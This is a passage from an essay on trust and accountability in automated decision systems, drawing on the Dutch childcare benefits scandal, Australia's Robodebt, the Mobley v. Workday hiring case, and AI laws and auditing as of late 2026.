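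Telling reviewers when to be suspicious looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light may have made them think harder, or they may have just followed it, in which case they would do badly whenever all the models shared a mistake.

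### What people say they trust

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

It is hard to say whether 46% is too high or too low, because no single level of trust could suit both the Swedish mammography software and the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The 18-point gap between the two groups of countries is more informative. People in both groups use many of the same chatbots, so the gap probably reflects their hopes, experience and institutions more than the quality of the software.

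People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. In the same survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work admitted to relying on its output without checking its accuracy. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Scepticism among the public or a workforce is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

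### When review adds protection

Human review can only correct the decisions that reach a reviewer. If a program ranks 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, a person approves every interview, but nobody checks the 950 applications that the program ranked lower. The employer could still say that a human makes all the hiring decisions, even though the review would not protect applicants whom the program wrongly ranked low.

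The reviewer also needs a way to get information that the system lacks. An official who rereads the data that produced a flag will often make the same mistake as the system, but one who phones the claimant may learn that the "undeclared income" was a loan from her sister. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that fits this, covering more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of doctors and AI models did better than either alone because doctors and models made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out when the researchers combined their answers.

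Such differences disappear if the reviewer sees the machine's answer first and adopts it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people who decide for themselves before seeing the advice rely less on it when it is wrong. DWP goes further by never showing its reviewers the risk rating.

Staff must also be willing to disagree with the system. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An official with five minutes per file and a target for refusals would have even less reason to object. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier,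 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), but knowing about the bias does not give an official more time to review each file.

Even a careful reviewer with enough time cannot see a disparity between groups in one file. The benefits office would have to compare the groups' error rates across many decisions, both before and after review, because staff can add or remove bias.

The office can test whether its review works by mixing made-up files with known answers into the claims that staff review. Suppose staff overturn 60% of the wrong flags among these files and 4% of the right ones. If they do equally well on real claims, the share of correct decisions on flagged claims will rise from 25% to 69%, so the review is worth having. But staff would still refuse 240 of the 600 honest people whom the screen flags in each batch.

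## Who answers for the decision

Any apology or payment to those 240 people would have to come from the people who built the screen, bought it or acted on its flags. Many philosophers who deny that anyone can trust AI think that trust belongs with those people instead. Al gives a practical reason in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn has no effect on the next route it suggests, but blaming a developer or an office can change what it does next.

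By Al's test of responding to trust, a hospital with indifferent staff would be untrustworthy even if its care were perfect. A benefits claimant can't easily tell whether an office's staff are indifferent, because she never meets most of them. It is easier to check whether the office is accountable, meaning that someone has to explain its decisions to people who can question them and impose a consequence. Accountability has four parts:

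- A named party: an identifiable person or body is responsible for the decision, including the software's part in it.
- A duty to give reasons: the office has to tell her why it refused her claim, in enough detail for her to spot a mistake.
- A way to contest: she can put her case to someone who did not make the decision and has the power to change it.
- A consequence: if the office was wrong, it has to pay her what it owes, and carelessness costs the office or its managers something.

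A right of appeal is of little use to a claimant who doesn't know what the office thinks she did wrong, so if one part of accountability is missing, the others can become less useful. Accountability gives her a reason to rely on the office beforehand only if the office expects to face consequences and takes more care as a result; otherwise, it only gives her a remedy afterwards.

### The responsibility gap

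Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be to blame for what a learning system does. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument runs:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it.
2. A system that learns its own rules can produce outputs that nobody chose or could have foreseen.
3. The system cannot be to blame either.
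4. So when such an output harms someone, nobody is to blame.

The usual reply is that people control the choice to use the system. Nobody in the benefits office decided that the screen should flag this particular claimant, but a manager decided to use the screen, to hold up payments during checks and to give officials only a few minutes per file. The manager could have known from tests that the screen would flag about 600 honest people in each batch, though not which ones. Premise 2 is false of the number of mistakes, even if it is true of a single mistake. A company that sells a drug knowing it will injure one patient in a hundred cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which patient.

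Bryson adds that banks and governments are made up of people, who also learn and act on their own initiative, and whose brains are harder to inspect than any software. Yet societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what. Bryson would make software companies liable for damage unless they can prove they took proper care in building, testing and monitoring their systems.

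Sometimes the gap in responsibility is real. Suppose the office tested the screen thoroughly and gave its reviewers plenty of time, but the reviewers still refused an honest claim. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, and under Bryson's rule a careful developer would owe nothing. But the claimant needs her money more than she needs someone to blame, and the office can owe her reasons, a correction and a payment without being at fault. Manufacturers in many countries similarly have to compensate people injured by defective products, even if they were careful.

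It is probably more common for several organisations to be involved and to blame one another. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, the Californian hiring case, asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. If the employers did not know the tool did this and the law did not cover vendors, perhaps nobody would be liable.

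In its July 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants to sue a vendor as the employer's agent. According to Mondaq, the judge distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet because employers delegate no responsibility to a spreadsheet, while Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, which is traditionally the employer's job. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

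Blame can also fall wrongly on a worker who had little control over the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone". An official with five minutes per file could easily end up in this position. The named party should therefore be someone with the power to change the system or switch it off.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

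The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. In 2013, the tax authority started using a risk model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority suspended payments to the people with the highest scores, and an official then reviewed their files without knowing why they had scored highly.

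Harsh rules then turned small errors into large debts. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €15,000 a year, and the state paid €14,400 and left her to pay €600. If she paid only €550, the authority could demand all €14,400 back. If it also labelled her a fraudster, it automatically treated any debt above €3,000 as a sign of intent or gross negligence and refused to let her pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

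Officials also targeted people without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The authority was under pressure to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to accuse people whether or not they were guilty.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and this seems right. The model made people without Dutch citizenship more likely to come under suspicion. But even a model that flagged only applications with real errors would have flagged the parent who underpaid by €50, and the authority could still have demanded €14,400 from her.

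The government has recognised more than 42,000 parents as victims, according to a record from the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. Answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026) show that the government initially refused to recognise 14,805 of them. Each recognised parent has received at least €30,000, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications service.

Many parents are still waiting for further compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, reports more than 20,000 requests for further damages. Without new procedures, the committee handling them would have needed at least another ten to twenty years. Poor records add to the difficulty. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The minister responsible rejects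 this and refuses to reassess every case, but says that the authority's postal records cannot show how parents responded to its letters.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021 but regrouped 225 days later, according to a Politico report in the AI Incident Database. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of data on dual nationality (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*), a payment from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

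### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked the earnings reported by people on benefits against tax records, without using machine learning. People had to report their earnings every fortnight. The scheme divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could prove otherwise.

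The method fails for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she would receive a demand for A$6,500. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

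According to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*, the scheme wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people, an average of about A$1,800 each. Some lost far more. In 2017, the benefits agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne (Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026)). The government has since refunded the money and settled a group lawsuit.

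A royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but later did. In March 2026, it announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department who were helping to prepare the proposal for ministers, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent official who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The other four were cleared, including Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice.

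NACC referred neither Withnell nor Wilson for prosecution. It had too little admissible evidence, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions and statements from its investigation. The rules that helped investigators get an explanation, one part of accountability, therefore made another part, a criminal penalty, less likely.

A clerk could have checked Robodebt's arithmetic on paper, so nobody could blame it on a system that had learned something unexpected. The responsibility gap argument therefore does not apply, yet Robodebt's victims had as much trouble getting anyone to answer for their losses as the Dutch parents did. What officials did and concealed was the main obstacle in both countries, more than software that nobody could understand. This supports the view that people should ask whether they can trust the institution. It also shows that the answer may be no, and that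 shifting trust from a machine to its owner does not by itself make the trust deserved.

### What the law now requires

The law can give people reason to rely on a system before it makes a decision about them, or it can help them only afterwards. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Before a decision | After a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Testing, records, human oversight | Explanation of the system's role |
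| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Notice, limits on fully automated decisions | Explanation, human review, a way to contest |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since 2023 | Yearly bias audit, notice to applicants | Fines for employers |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice | Explanation, correction, human review |
| US discrimination law, as in *Mobley v. Workday* | In force, but the case is undecided | No specific duty to test software | Possible damages |

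The EU AI Act would give people the strongest grounds for relying on AI systems. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Their developers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and test for accuracy before selling them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May to delay them until December 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions this decision among the pressures for deregulation. Until the duties apply, a claimant cannot assume that anyone has done these checks. Even then, most developers of such systems will assess their own compliance.

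The GDPR already gives people rights over decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects on them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

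This is mainly a remedy, because the customer gets the explanation after the refusal and still has to find the mistake. The word "solely" also excludes many decisions. In 2023, the same court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, an office whose staff approve every flag without reading the file would probably have to respect these rights, while an office whose staff review each file carefully might not.

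New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, both at issue in the Workday case. Equal selection rates would not show that the tool chooses good candidates, since picking names at random would tend to produce them.

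Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

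Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills. An employer that cared only about money would comply if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeded the cost of an audit. If an audit cost $20,000 and 200 days of violations would cost $300,000, the employer would pay for the audit only if it thought the chance of a penalty was above about 7%. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city had received just two complaints about such tools in about two years, so many employers could reasonably expect to avoid a penalty.

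Colorado moved from prevention to remedy before its 2024 AI act took effect. The act would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). Organisations will also no longer have to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin. The remaining duties include telling people about the system, explaining individual decisions, correcting errors and offering human review (Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). A legal challenge by xAI could still delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

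No court has decided whether the software in *Mobley v. Workday* discriminated. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none, and that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 the judge confirmed that job applicants can sue over tools that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally. Workday replied that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as race or age. Such tools could still discriminate unintentionally, as the hospital tool that predicted costs did without using race.

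Workday's November filings show how hard it is to prove such a case. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday also says the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the case data did not include it. Applicants said they were rejected or ignored by 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and by nearly 500 that had not, which Workday presents as evidence against the claim. But most applications fail with or without software, so it would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each kind of employer. A hearing on whether the applicants can continue as a group is due on 9 March 2027. For now, the case gives applicants a possible remedy and vendors a reason to test their tools in case they have to defend them.

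### Who audits the auditors

An auditor can give people grounds for relying on a system before it harms anyone, but only if the auditor can find faults and is free to report them. New York City bars auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a more lenient one next year. Financial auditing had a similar problem. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees until accounting fraud bankrupted Enron in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect audit firms, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. A regulator could go further with automated decision systems by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on vendors.

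Independence is not enough without access. Australia's Ombudsman did not work for the department that ran Robodebt, but Wilson was still able to mislead the investigation. An auditor therefore needs original records as well as officials' accounts of them. For a claims screen, these would include:

- every scored claim, including those the screen did not flag, and the final decision on each
- the characteristics the audit has to compare, such as age and disability, which the auditor can hold in confidence
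- the system itself, with the settings the office uses, so that the auditor can run it on new cases
- complaints, earlier tests and legal advice, which show what managers knew

Some of these records are sensitive, and a vendor may object that access would expose its trade secrets. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests letting an independent body see the material in confidence and decide what to release. The auditor should still be free to publish the error rates and the methods used to calculate them, because a claimant cannot rely on a result that the office can suppress.

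Someone also has to check the auditor's work, but a regulator can do this without repeating every audit. If it re-examines a random 5% of them, an auditor who falsifies 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one picked. Regulators need checking too. New York City's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies for compliance with the hiring law and found one problem. When the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.
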